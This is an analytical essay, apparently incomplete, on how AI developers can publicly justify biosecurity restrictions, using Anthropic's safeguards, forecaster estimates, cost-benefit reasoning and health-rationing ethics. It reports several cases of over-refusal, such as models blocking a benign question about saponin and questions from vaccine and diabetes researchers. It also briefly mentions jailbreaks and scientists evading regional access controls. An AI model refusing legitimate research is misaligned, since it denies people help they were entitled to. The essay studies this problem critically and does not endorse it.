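# How AI developers can publicly justify safety restrictions built around low-probability threats

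## Why these restrictions are hard to defend in public

Companies that develop large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, stop them from answering some questions because the answers might help someone kill large numbers of people. Biology attracts some of the heaviest restrictions, but much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Very few of the people who ask about such things want to hurt anyone. A restriction aimed at those few mostly affects everyone else, and the developer has to justify it to people who know what they lost but can't see the threat that prompted it.

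In September 2026 Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham, asked several models about a laboratory method for finding microbes in patients' samples. These samples usually contain far more human DNA than microbial DNA, so the method uses saponin, a soap-like plant compound, to burst the human cells. An enzyme then destroys the DNA that spills out, leaving mostly microbial DNA to sequence. Quick wanted to know how saponin acts on mammalian cell membranes and why the method works best in salty conditions.

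In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Quick and Bede Constantinides, who owns the site bede.im, report trying one prompt on several AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 declined on biosecurity grounds. The earlier Claude Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Quick graded the answers at between 60% and 85%. Their table of results includes a remark beside the refusal: "Soap more dangerous than previously thought?" The notice they received from Opus 5.5 explained that a more capable model has stronger safeguards, which "can sometimes flag biology-research-adjacent work". That is a reason to have safeguards in general, and it would apply equally to any flagged question. Constantinides and Quick call their test a single example, but it is hard to see what the refusal prevented in this case, since the open-weight models supplied the answer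 for between four cents and a dollar.

A refusal occurs when a model declines to answer all or part of a request. Often a separate automated system, called a safety classifier, makes the decision by screening requests or answers and blocking those it flags. Some products use a fallback instead of a refusal, handing the flagged request to a less capable model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, which redirected almost every biology question at its launch in 2026. A harmless request that a classifier flags is a false positive, and refusing a request that was legitimate and safe to answer is over-refusal. Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of very likely benign content that its classifiers block anyway.

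### From a threshold to a blocked question

Anthropic's May 2025 decision on its model Claude Opus 4 is the best-documented example of how such a block comes about. It began with the company's published Responsible Scaling Policy, in place since September 2023, which commits Anthropic to stronger protections once its models reach certain abilities. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy also committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

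Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force for Opus 4, sets a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Until then, it needs only the baseline protections of AI Safety Level 2, which include training it to refuse dangerous requests. A model that crosses the threshold needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse and tighter security against theft of the model.

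Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if it reflects a fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the scale of training) or six months of accumulated improvements in technique. A model that qualifies gets a comprehensive assessment, in which the company tries to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If it cannot, Anthropic commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". So a model can end up under ASL-3 because testers found a dangerous ability or because they failed to establish that it was absent, and the user sees the same block in both cases.

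Anthropic's trials of Claude Opus 4 undermined any confident claim that the model was safe, but they did not establish that a novice could use it to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes these as uplift trials, where uplift means the ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other available means, such as a search engine. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and participants with Opus 4 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. The company itself called the trials imperfect proxies, because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

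When Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections, it said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required them and might remove or adjust them if further tests came out well. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company was not claiming to know that the model was dangerous, only that it seemed "close enough that we can't rule it out". In the same interview, Kaplan said the company's modelling suggested that synthesising something like COVID with the model's advice "might be possible". These statements are compatible, but a reader who remembers only the remark about COVID will think that Anthropic had found evidence that the model was dangerous.

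The last step was the classifiers, which Anthropic trained on artificial examples of harmful and harmless CBRN requests and answers and used to monitor both sides of a conversation in real time. They targeted only long chains of help with a weapons project that went beyond what a person could already do without a language model, and did not target single, commonly available facts. Anthropic acknowledged that the system "may still occasionally affect legitimate queries" and published a detailed report on the safeguards.

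The uncertainty persisted. Looking back in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were released before the results came in. The company conceded that its internal doubt made for "a weak external case" when it asked the rest of the industry to act. Biologists whose questions are blocked hear much the same case, and they have more reason than other developers to resent it.

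Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) places Opus 4 well below the point at which it could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. The May 2025 threshold concerned novices, so this later statement does not retract the 2025 decision, though it looks as if it does.

### A visible cost and an attack that does not happen

People blocked by a classifier know it immediately, and many can describe exactly what they were doing. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, written by someone working on a Lassa fever vaccine, raises the concern that such safeguards most affect people who study endemic diseases in poorer countries. Complaints extend beyond Anthropic. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one anonymous user reports a block on a question about acidity inside virus-infected cells,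 and another says that a model "occasionally censors completely benign requests" in diabetes research. These are anecdotes, and the people who post them are the annoyed ones. Still, developers acknowledge the problem, and Anthropic's help page *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns customers that false positives can occur.

When a threat is rare enough, even a very good classifier will block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that one biology request in a million comes from someone planning an attack, and that a classifier always catches that request but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it stops one attacker and about a thousand other people. Almost everyone who can talk publicly about being blocked will therefore be describing a mistake.

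The benefit is much harder to observe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000 without the restriction and 1 in 2,000 with it. Halving the risk is a large achievement, but the chance of a year without an attack only rises from 99.9% to 99.95%, so such a year is almost no evidence of whether the restriction works. Even a hundred of them would raise the odds that it works by only about 5%. The developer therefore cannot cite the absence of attacks as a success, since a useless restriction would very probably have had the same record, and a critic cannot cite it as proof that the threat was imaginary.

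These restrictions are also hard to defend because their reasoning departs from ordinary safety practice. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that tests of AI models should concentrate first on abilities that could lead to a pandemic. They acknowledge that traditional biosafety gives more attention to smaller harms that are common and expected. Scientists' training in laboratory safety is mostly about accidents that do happen, so a rule built around an event with hardly any track record may well seem unserious to them. Anthropic openly classes AI-assisted biological attack among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and notes that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk.

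Misuse in computer security, by contrast, happens often enough to count. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in a single year, including only those with enough detail to classify. The share that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. In one case that Anthropic describes, intruders took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Outsiders can check at least part of this. Microsoft published its own report on a method that one of the groups used, and Verizon included some of the figures in its annual review of data breaches. A programmer inconvenienced by a cyber safeguard can therefore look up real break-ins of the kind it is meant to stop.

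The same threat report describes five biology cases. In each, working scientists got around Anthropic's regional limits and used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme. The company withheld the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents, and wrote of the scientists: "We do not assert that they intended harm." It presented the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers are evading its controls, and said explicitly that they were not evidence of an imminent attack with Claude's help. In the two cases involving venoms and toxins, the classifier allowed most of the work by design, because the same compounds might become medicines.

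Even a developer that can read the conversations often cannot tell whether it has seen a threat. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told *The New York Times* that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone like a comic-book villain, and called the situation "incredibly nuanced". Engadget relayed his remark in an article headlined *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, a claim the company had declined to make. Arguing in public pushes developers towards the same kind of overstatement, because people are persuaded by "we caught someone" but mostly not by "we could not rule it out".

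### Right, entitled, accepted

People arguing about a blocked question tend to conflate three issues: whether the restriction is right, whether the developer is entitled to impose it, and whether people accept it.

Whether a safety restriction is right depends on how much harm it prevents and what users lose. Constantinides and Quick object on these grounds that the guardrails are too sensitive and erratic. They have good evidence from an earlier Claude model, which in the same week refused a test question about the structure of DNA and freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses. The account on bede.im contains no objection to Anthropic's right to restrict its own product, and better classifiers would fully resolve the complaint.

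Better classifiers would not satisfy someone who doubts that the company should be making the decision at all. A developer can get every individual block right and still lack the legitimacy to impose the rule. When ASL-3 took effect, as Perrigo pointed out, the policy behind it was voluntary, Anthropic alone judged whether it was complying, and the only outside penalty for breaking the policy was damage to its reputation. The company can also rewrite the policy, and Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, as Anthropic notes. That requirement gives the company some public backing for having a threshold, but it does not settle who should decide whether a question about saponin crosses it.

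Acceptance depends on how people respond to a restriction, and it does not always accompany the other two. Users may tolerate a badly drawn restriction because they never run into it, or reject a well-drawn one because it interrupted their work. They may also leave. The diabetes researcher on OpenAI's forum planned to go back to Claude once patience ran out, apparently in the hope of fewer interruptions. Another user in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* complained that researchers in small university laboratories could not get the enterprise access that might have spared them the blocks. A clearer explanation of the biological threat would not resolve that complaint about fairness.

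## When a small chance of catastrophe justifies a restriction

The usual case for a restriction compares the harm it prevents with the trouble it causes. On this argument, a developer that blocks some biology questions should go on blocking them as long as

M × p × L > F × c

On the left, M is the number of malicious requests the classifier stops, p is the chance that answering one of them would have led to a catastrophe, and L is the loss from that catastrophe. On the right, F is the number of false positives and c is the average loss from each. p covers only the difference the answer makes, so an attacker who would have failed even with the answer, or succeeded without it, adds nothing to the left side.

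To illustrate the formula with invented figures, suppose a developer receives 10 million biology requests a year, ten of them from people planning an attack. The classifier catches 95% of these ten, or 9.5 on average. It also flags 1% of the harmless requests, or about 100,000, so roughly one flag in 10,500 is correct. If each false flag costs the user $10 in lost time or a poorer answer, the false flags cost $1 million in total. The restriction then breaks even if each malicious request it stops would have caused about $105,000 in expected damage. That corresponds to a p of about 1 in 10 million for a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or about 1 in 100,000 for one costing $10 billion.

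A classifier can therefore be worth having even if it is wrong 10,000 times for every time it is right. This result depends on the figure of $10 a flag, which may be fair for a student who rephrases the question and moves on but is far too low for a laboratory that loses a week. At $1,000 a flag, both break-even chances rise a hundredfold, to about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

A developer can count its flags, review a sample to see how many were mistakes, and ask users how a block affected them, but it can't measure p in these ways. Nobody has a record of attackers who got an answer and went on to start an epidemic, and nobody can observe what would have followed a blocked request. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, a 2017 paper on the chance of human extinction from biological weapons, offers its estimates only as "initial guesses" because there is no historical record.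 *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of research on AI in particular, describes the existing studies as nascent and often speculative. Uplift trials have improved on that, but they measure how well people do at particular tasks, which is only part of what p covers.

### One answer for everyone who asks

The formula pools everyone who sends a request, and a biologist whose request is blocked may well object to being grouped with strangers. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to think and behave, contains an argument for this pooling. Claude usually cannot check who is asking, and many people may send it much the same message. Its response is therefore in effect a policy for all of them, even though each user experiences it as part of a private conversation. For this reason, Claude should imagine the whole range of people who might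 plausibly send a message and choose the response that works out best across that group.

This reasoning can favour answering as well as refusing. It may be best to answer a question that could at worst help someone shoplift, even if many of the people asking have bad motives. But if the answer could help someone start an epidemic, refusing may be best even if nearly everyone asking is innocent.

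A virologist who gets an odd question from a stranger can ask what it is for, and a misjudgement affects one conversation. Other virologists will make different mistakes. A model, by contrast, repeats its misjudgement with every user who sends the question, which multiplies the harm of a wrong refusal as much as that of a wrong answer.

On the policy view, refusing a request does not accuse the person who sent it. The argument for refusing already assumes that almost everyone who asks is harmless, so a biologist who truthfully says they are harmless has not answered it. A better reply would be that the developer could tell the senders apart. Stating a purpose in the request does little to help, because an attacker can type the same sentence. Verified access, which lifts some restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, helps more because the developer no longer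 has to give everyone the same answer.

The argument also doesn't settle how widely to draw the group. If it includes only people who ask how saponin acts on cell membranes, there is hardly any danger to weigh against what they lose from a restriction. Widening it to everyone whose question touches on biology gets the saponin question blocked because of other people's unrelated questions. A developer that uses a coarse classifier is choosing the wider group without arguing for it. A well-reasoned policy would use the narrowest group that the system can reliably recognise.

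When Anthropic announced the constitution, it said that models "need to understand why we want them to behave in certain ways". Those reasons are at least as useful to the people whose questions the models decline.

### What forecasters think the risk is

Since nobody can measure the risk, researchers have asked people to forecast it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by Williams, Righetti and colleagues, collected forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

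The researchers also asked how much protections would reduce the risk. If AI allowed half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with two measures in place. The first combined a requirement that the most advanced models stay closed, so that nobody could download them, with safeguards against jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions. The second was a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The study therefore supports the claim that experts expect protections to work, but it does not show how much of the drop they would credit to one company's refusals.

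Forecasters also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters on a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* and again got a median of 0.3%. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold gap. Their question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and blocking attackers does little to prevent accidents. After an uplift trial found less benefit than most had predicted, 65 of the forecasters answered again. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed, though 30 of them did not change their estimates.

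*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) breaks the risk into parts: the number of people at several levels of training, the share who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the number of people who would die. Righetti considered a future AI that enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesise influenza and also helped them plan an attack. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group rose from 0.15% to 1.0% (90% range 0.15% to 13%). Eleven reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

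Breaking the risk estimate into separate inputs lets critics see which ones they disagree with. But one input, the share of science graduates who would try to make a virus in a given year, would be very hard to confirm with data. Righetti estimated that, without help from AI, about 3 in 100 million would try.

These are yearly risks, whereas p is a chance per request, but multiplying M by p gives roughly the amount by which a restriction lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe. A developer can therefore work out how large that reduction needs to be without knowing M or p. In the worked example, the restriction costs users $1 million a year, so it pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in a million. The epidemics in these surveys would cause about a trillion dollars of harm. Righetti equates 12,000 expected deaths with roughly $100 billion, and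 at that rate 100,000 deaths would cost a little over $800 billion.

Most forecasters' estimates would justify a restriction that cheap. Even a forecaster at the lower quartile, who puts the whole risk at 0.005%, only has to believe that the restriction removes a fiftieth of it. A similar restriction that cost a much larger group of users $1 billion a year would have to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The median expert in the 2025 study expected the full set of protections to lower it by 0.85 percentage points in the scenario where AI had made influenza easy to synthesise. The restriction would be justified if refusals accounted for at least an eighth of that reduction. It would not be justified on the lower-quartile forecaster's estimate, because the whole risk is a twentieth of the required reduction, unless existing restrictions are the reason the risk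 is so small.

Whether a burdensome restriction is justified thus depends on whose forecast the developer believes. Clancy (2024) faced the same problem in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, which examines whether faster science is worth the danger of engineered pandemics. Clancy used forecasts from a tournament of 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts in the relevant risks. Even after the participants had debated one another and revised their answers, the experts' forecasts implied a yearly risk of extinction 140 times higher than the superforecasters' did. In one version of Clancy's model, the experts' forecasts imply that anyone who values the future at more than a century of present welfare should oppose speeding up science, while the superforecasters' forecasts imply that only someone who places an enormous value on the distant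 future should.

Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and some evidence supports this. They came closest to predicting the result of the trial that Parry and colleagues studied, while the virologists did worst, although Parry and colleagues warn against concluding much from one noisy result. Forecasters overestimated how much a model would help novices in the lab, but they have also been too complacent. Most participants in the 2025 study did not expect AI to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. These errors don't show whether the forecasts of an epidemic are too high or too low.

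### Deciding without a reliable probability

A developer that distrusts all of these numbers still has to decide whether to impose a restriction. One option is to take precautions before the evidence is conclusive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses asbestos to show why people want precautionary rules, since it was often too late to prevent severe damage by the time scientists had established the link with lung disease.

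Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, exists when people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) thinks that pure cases are rare and that regulators can usually give a range. Sometimes a range is enough to justify a rule. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it even without a more precise estimate. The cheap restriction in the worked example is close to such a case, but the billion-dollar one is not, because credible forecasts fall on both sides of its break-even point.

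For harder cases, Sunstein considers the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, defended a precautionary version of it for situations where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and people care little about what they give up by avoiding it. Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic.

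An engineered epidemic meets most of these conditions fairly easily. The condition that people care little about what they give up is harder to meet, and whether a restriction meets it depends on what the developer blocks. Hardly anyone would mind losing instructions for making a virus spread more easily. But losing a model's help mattered to the Lassa vaccine researcher, and it might also matter to the people the vaccine is for. Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and safety. He finds maximin most sensible when the precaution does not itself cause extremely significant losses. By that test, blocking a few dangerous techniques is much easier to defend than blocking most of biology.

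A restriction can have a worst case too. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argued that a strong precautionary principle is "literally paralyzing" because every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Blocking questions about pathogens might delay a vaccine or diagnostic test needed in the next epidemic. Developers who cite the worst case of answering such questions should also be ready to discuss the worst that could happen if their models refuse.

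A better argument for precaution is that a developer can lift a temporary block later but cannot take back an answer. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed that when a harm is irreversible and its size and likelihood are unknown, regulators should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. A temporary block works in much the same way, and Anthropic's provisional use of ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 fits this reasoning. But users go without the blocked answers for as long as the block lasts, which becomes harder to justify if the tests never settle anything. Anthropic's later account of a "zone of ambiguity" suggests that this is a real possibility.

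### Fear as a guide to small risks

Sunstein also made one of the best-known arguments against catastrophe-driven rules. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argued that when an outcome is frightening enough, people focus on how bad it is and think too little about how likely it is. The psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated this most clearly by asking people what they would pay to avoid an experiment that might end badly. The median offer to avoid a $20 penalty was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful electric shock, the offers at the same two probabilities were $7 and $10.

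Sunstein then asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. Making the risk ten times larger raised the average payment by 173% when the question described the cancer plainly and by 81% when it described the cancer in gruesome detail. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the one with the shocks.

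People have trouble with small probabilities even when they are not frightened. Sunstein reports a study by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people were willing to pay about the same premium for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. The first and last are the break-even probabilities in the worked example. Most people will not be able to judge by intuition whether the restriction is worth it, and a frightening description of the threat could persuade them to support it at either probability.

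This is a good reason to distrust popular alarm as evidence, but not to ignore small risks, because people also make the opposite mistake. In another study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying on a given trip was 0.00000025. Sunstein points out that a person can sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk, but a regulator should not if 200 million people face it, since that comes to 400 expected victims. A developer with a very large number of users is in the regulator's position. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds that people sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss matters, and that politicians put off precautions that impose costs now for benefits much later.

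Developers can correct both mistakes by publishing a probability estimate that others can challenge. Anthropic's 2025 rule did not require one, and treated a threshold as crossed if the company could not rule out danger. This precaution is defensible, but it leaves users who suspect that the restriction is based on fear with nothing to check.

### Tiny chances and enormous losses

If the loss on the left side of the formula is large enough, almost any restriction passes. Suppose an answer could lead to human extinction and each life is worth about $8 million, as Righetti's conversion implies. The loss is then around $66 quadrillion, and the break-even chance in the worked example drops to about 1 in 600 billion. No evidence could show that a question about saponin carries a smaller risk than that. Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and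 promises a reward in return. If the promised reward is large enough, handing over the wallet seems worthwhile even when the chance that the promise is true is minute.

Defenders of biology restrictions can reply that they do not need numbers like these. The forecasts above put the yearly chance of a very deadly epidemic at around a few tenths of a percent, and people routinely insure against events that unlikely. The chance per request looks tiny only because it divides a modest yearly risk among many requests. This reply depends on the forecasts, so someone who agrees with the lowest quarter of forecasters will find it much less convincing.

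Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic also excludes the mugger, though less neatly than it seems to, because, as Sunstein notes, anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already roughly judged its probability. The requirement can't replace an estimate, but it does mean that anyone proposing a restriction must explain how the answer could lead to the disaster, in terms an expert would find credible.

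The formula should also include the small chance that blocking leads to a disaster. Counting speculative catastrophes only as reasons to block would decide the result in advance. Suppose one false positive in a billion held up work that would have prevented a trillion-dollar epidemic. That would add $1,000 to the average cost of a false positive, a hundred times the $10 in the worked example. Nobody knows whether one in a billion is too high or too low.

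Finally, each extension of a restriction needs its own justification, because the argument from a small chance of catastrophe weakens as the restriction grows. If the developer in the worked example replaced its classifier with a refusal of all 10 million biology requests, it would stop, on average, another half of a malicious request and add 9.9 million false positives, at a cost of $99 million. Even for a trillion-dollar loss, the extension would be worthwhile only if p were above about 1 in 5,000, nearly 2,000 times the chance that justified the classifier. The launch restrictions on Claude Fable 5 came close to this kind of blanket refusal, although a fallback usually inconveniences the user less than a refusal does.

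### Asking another model

Blocked users can object that another model will answer, and they can test this themselves. Four open-weight models answered the saponin question that Claude Opus 5.5 declined. Clancy, writing in 2024, thought it unlikely that anyone could prevent access to open models without strong guardrails. If every attacker switches to one of these models, the restriction prevents no attacks, so its expected benefit is zero however large the potential loss.

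Partial substitution weakens the argument less. If 90% of the attackers the classifier stops find equally good help elsewhere, its benefit falls by 90% and the break-even chance for a trillion-dollar loss rises from about 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 1 million. If 99% do, the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 100,000. The restriction is still worthwhile only if it originally passed the test by a wide enough margin to cover the increase.

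The objection depends on the alternatives being equally good. An open model that answers the saponin question may still be unable to guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a virus, where an attacker would most need help. The objection is therefore strongest against restrictions on ordinary laboratory knowledge and weakest against restrictions on help that only the most capable models can give. A developer that takes it seriously should keep testing the alternatives and stop blocking questions that freely available models answer well. Some attackers may also give up or make mistakes after a refusal, but nobody seems to know how many.

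The experts who forecast a drop from 1.25% to 0.4% assumed that the law kept the most advanced models closed. That assumption is false because powerful open models are in circulation, so developers should not quote the drop as the benefit of their own refusals. Part of the forecast drop also came from screening DNA orders, which can stop an attacker whichever model gave the advice.

Delay has some value even if every capability eventually spreads. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 criticized attempts to keep dangerous science secret because they succeed for "perhaps half a decade" at most. Clancy replies that several years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society, because defences might be ready by then. But a two-year delay mostly postpones the problem unless someone uses the time, as governments could by bringing in DNA screening.

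Substitution also reduces the burden of a restriction on legitimate users. If open models answer a blocked question cheaply, a biologist who is wrongly blocked can use them too and may lose only a few minutes. The restriction does worst when attackers can switch models but legitimate users cannot. A hospital laboratory may have permission to use only one supplier's model, and patient confidentiality may rule out the rest, while an attacker isn't bound by such rules.

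## What a private company owes the people it restricts

A biologist can have a fair complaint about a restriction even if it passes a cost-benefit test. In the worked example, the restriction makes everyone slightly safer by withholding $10 worth of help on each of about 100,000 harmless requests. The people who sent them did not choose the rule, cannot inspect the evidence behind it and often have nobody to appeal to. The test doesn't count any of this. It also assumes that a benefit to the public can make up for a burden on one group, and people reasonably disagree about when it can.

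Health insurers and public health services have faced similar disagreements for decades, because they regularly refuse to pay for treatments that would help some patients. General principles have not settled which refusals are fair. *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, a critique of the philosopher Norman Daniels, describes one conflict that theories of justice are too abstract to resolve: how far to favour the sickest patients when the same money would produce more health elsewhere. Some countries set up national commissions to write rationing principles, but *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) cites an argument that these principles were too general and unclear to use. Patients and doctors often suspected that only the "bottom line" counted.

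Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin proposed that people who cannot agree on principles might still agree on a fair process, which they called accountability for reasonableness. Their 2008 update, *Accountability for reasonableness*, gives four conditions. Decision makers must be fully open about the grounds for a decision. Those grounds must be reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant. Decision makers must be willing to revise the decision in light of new evidence and arguments, and somebody must make sure all of this happens.

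The framework suits AI developers partly because it was meant for private companies as well as governments. *Strengthening the Consumer Voice in Managed Care* (Sabin and Daniels, 2001) describes how early American managed care companies enraged patients and doctors by treating their criteria for "medical necessity" as proprietary. A biologist blocked by a classifier with unpublished criteria is in a similar position.

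The comparison with insurers is imperfect. An insurer that turns down one patient can spend the money on another member of the same plan, but when a developer blocks a biologist, the biologist loses help with their work to protect the public. People who have never used the model therefore also have a stake in the rule, so a developer can't meet the four conditions just by satisfying its customers.

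### A blocked question under the four conditions

Anthropic does fairly well on publicity for its rules, since anyone can read its capability threshold and its report on the safeguards, but it does worse for individual decisions. The notice about the saponin question, for instance, gave only a general reason. A biologist would learn more if Anthropic named the category of weapons work the classifier had flagged, or admitted that the question fell within the safety margin and was probably harmless. Sabin and Daniels distinguish disclosure, which can be done with "arcane phrases hidden in the fine print", from transparency, which they describe as a relationship and an ongoing process. A long policy document is closer to disclosure if the user cannot connect it to the blocked question.

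The relevance condition appeals to "fair-minded" people. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, describes them as seeking terms of cooperation they can justify to each other. Most biologists would accept preventing an epidemic as a relevant reason. They would be less persuaded if the developer's real reason was to avoid bad publicity or the expense of building a more accurate classifier. Cost can be a relevant reason in health care because members draw on the same funds, but a developer may keep the money it saves on its classifier.

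Other reasons are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. *The ethical canary* reports that critics find the relevance condition indeterminate, and Anthropic's "we can't rule it out" shows why. Someone who favours precaution will think this reason is plainly relevant, while someone who wants a probability will reply that it could justify blocking almost anything. Both may be fair-minded, and the framework provides no way to decide between them.

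Appeals are hard to design well. Sabin and Daniels say that American patients have consistently made limited use of them. A biologist who has lost $10 worth of time will probably rephrase the question or try another model before filling in a form, so the developer would learn little about its mistakes from a low number of appeals. Attackers could appeal too, and they would learn from a detailed reply what triggers the classifier. Verified access helps an individual who is repeatedly blocked, but a badly drawn category still restricts everyone else.

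Letting people challenge the category would be more useful. A developer could ask working biologists whether questions about bursting human cells should be blocked, then publish what it changed. The Massachusetts mental-health programme that Sabin and Daniels studied worked somewhat like this. Service users reviewed all 16 performance standards in its 2001 contract, four of which had been proposed by an advisory council of service users that met monthly. Daniels also cites a study of committees that decided on new medical technologies, which found that the single lay member of a cardiac committee was less effective than the three lay members of a cancer committee. One biologist on a panel of security specialists might likewise be less effective than several.

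Enforcement can be voluntary or come from public regulation. Voluntary enforcement is weak when, as at Anthropic, the company judges its own compliance. The new laws on catastrophic-risk frameworks add some outside pressure, but they address the worry that developers will be too lax, so a developer could publish an excellent framework and never look at a complaint from a blocked biologist.

Meeting all four conditions would still not settle whether the company should be making the decision. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities of a wait time management*, a Canadian case study, distinguishes legitimacy, the moral authority of the decision makers, from the fairness of their process, but says only that a commitment to fairness may enhance legitimacy.

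### Feeling fairly treated

Daniels and Sabin also expect a fair process to make decisions more acceptable to the people affected, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, a plan for a study of health-care decisions in England. The best-known evidence for this kind of effect comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on the police and courts. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and interviewed 804 of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts in between, later views of the authorities depended more on how fairly people thought officials had treated them than on whether the outcome favored them. People who regarded the authorities as legitimate were also more likely to say that they obeyed the law.

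The second interview let Tyler account for what people had thought beforehand. But the study did not randomly assign people to fair or unfair treatment, and someone who resents an outcome may remember the procedure as worse than it was. Dealing with a police officer is also very different from receiving an automated notice.

Tyler treated "legitimacy" as a feeling, which he measured by asking people whether they thought they ought to obey the authorities and whether they supported them. An organisation could score well on such questions without any good claim to be in charge. An experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) suggests how little an organisation might have to do to score well. Students working on a scheduling task rated the procedure as fairer when they could comment on their work target, even when the experimenter asked for their views only after setting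 it. They rated it fairer still when they could comment before the decision.

A comment box under each refusal would probably make users somewhat more accepting of a developer's restrictions, even if nobody read the comments, so that acceptance would not be evidence of greater legitimacy. Sabin and Daniels reject this sort of consultation because they think listening creates legitimacy only if it affects what the organisation does. They also think it eventually backfires, because people become cynical about organisations that claim to listen and then do nothing. Users could check whether complaints had any effect if the developer published which blocks it had narrowed in response and which complaints it had turned down.

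### Reasons that a developer cannot publish

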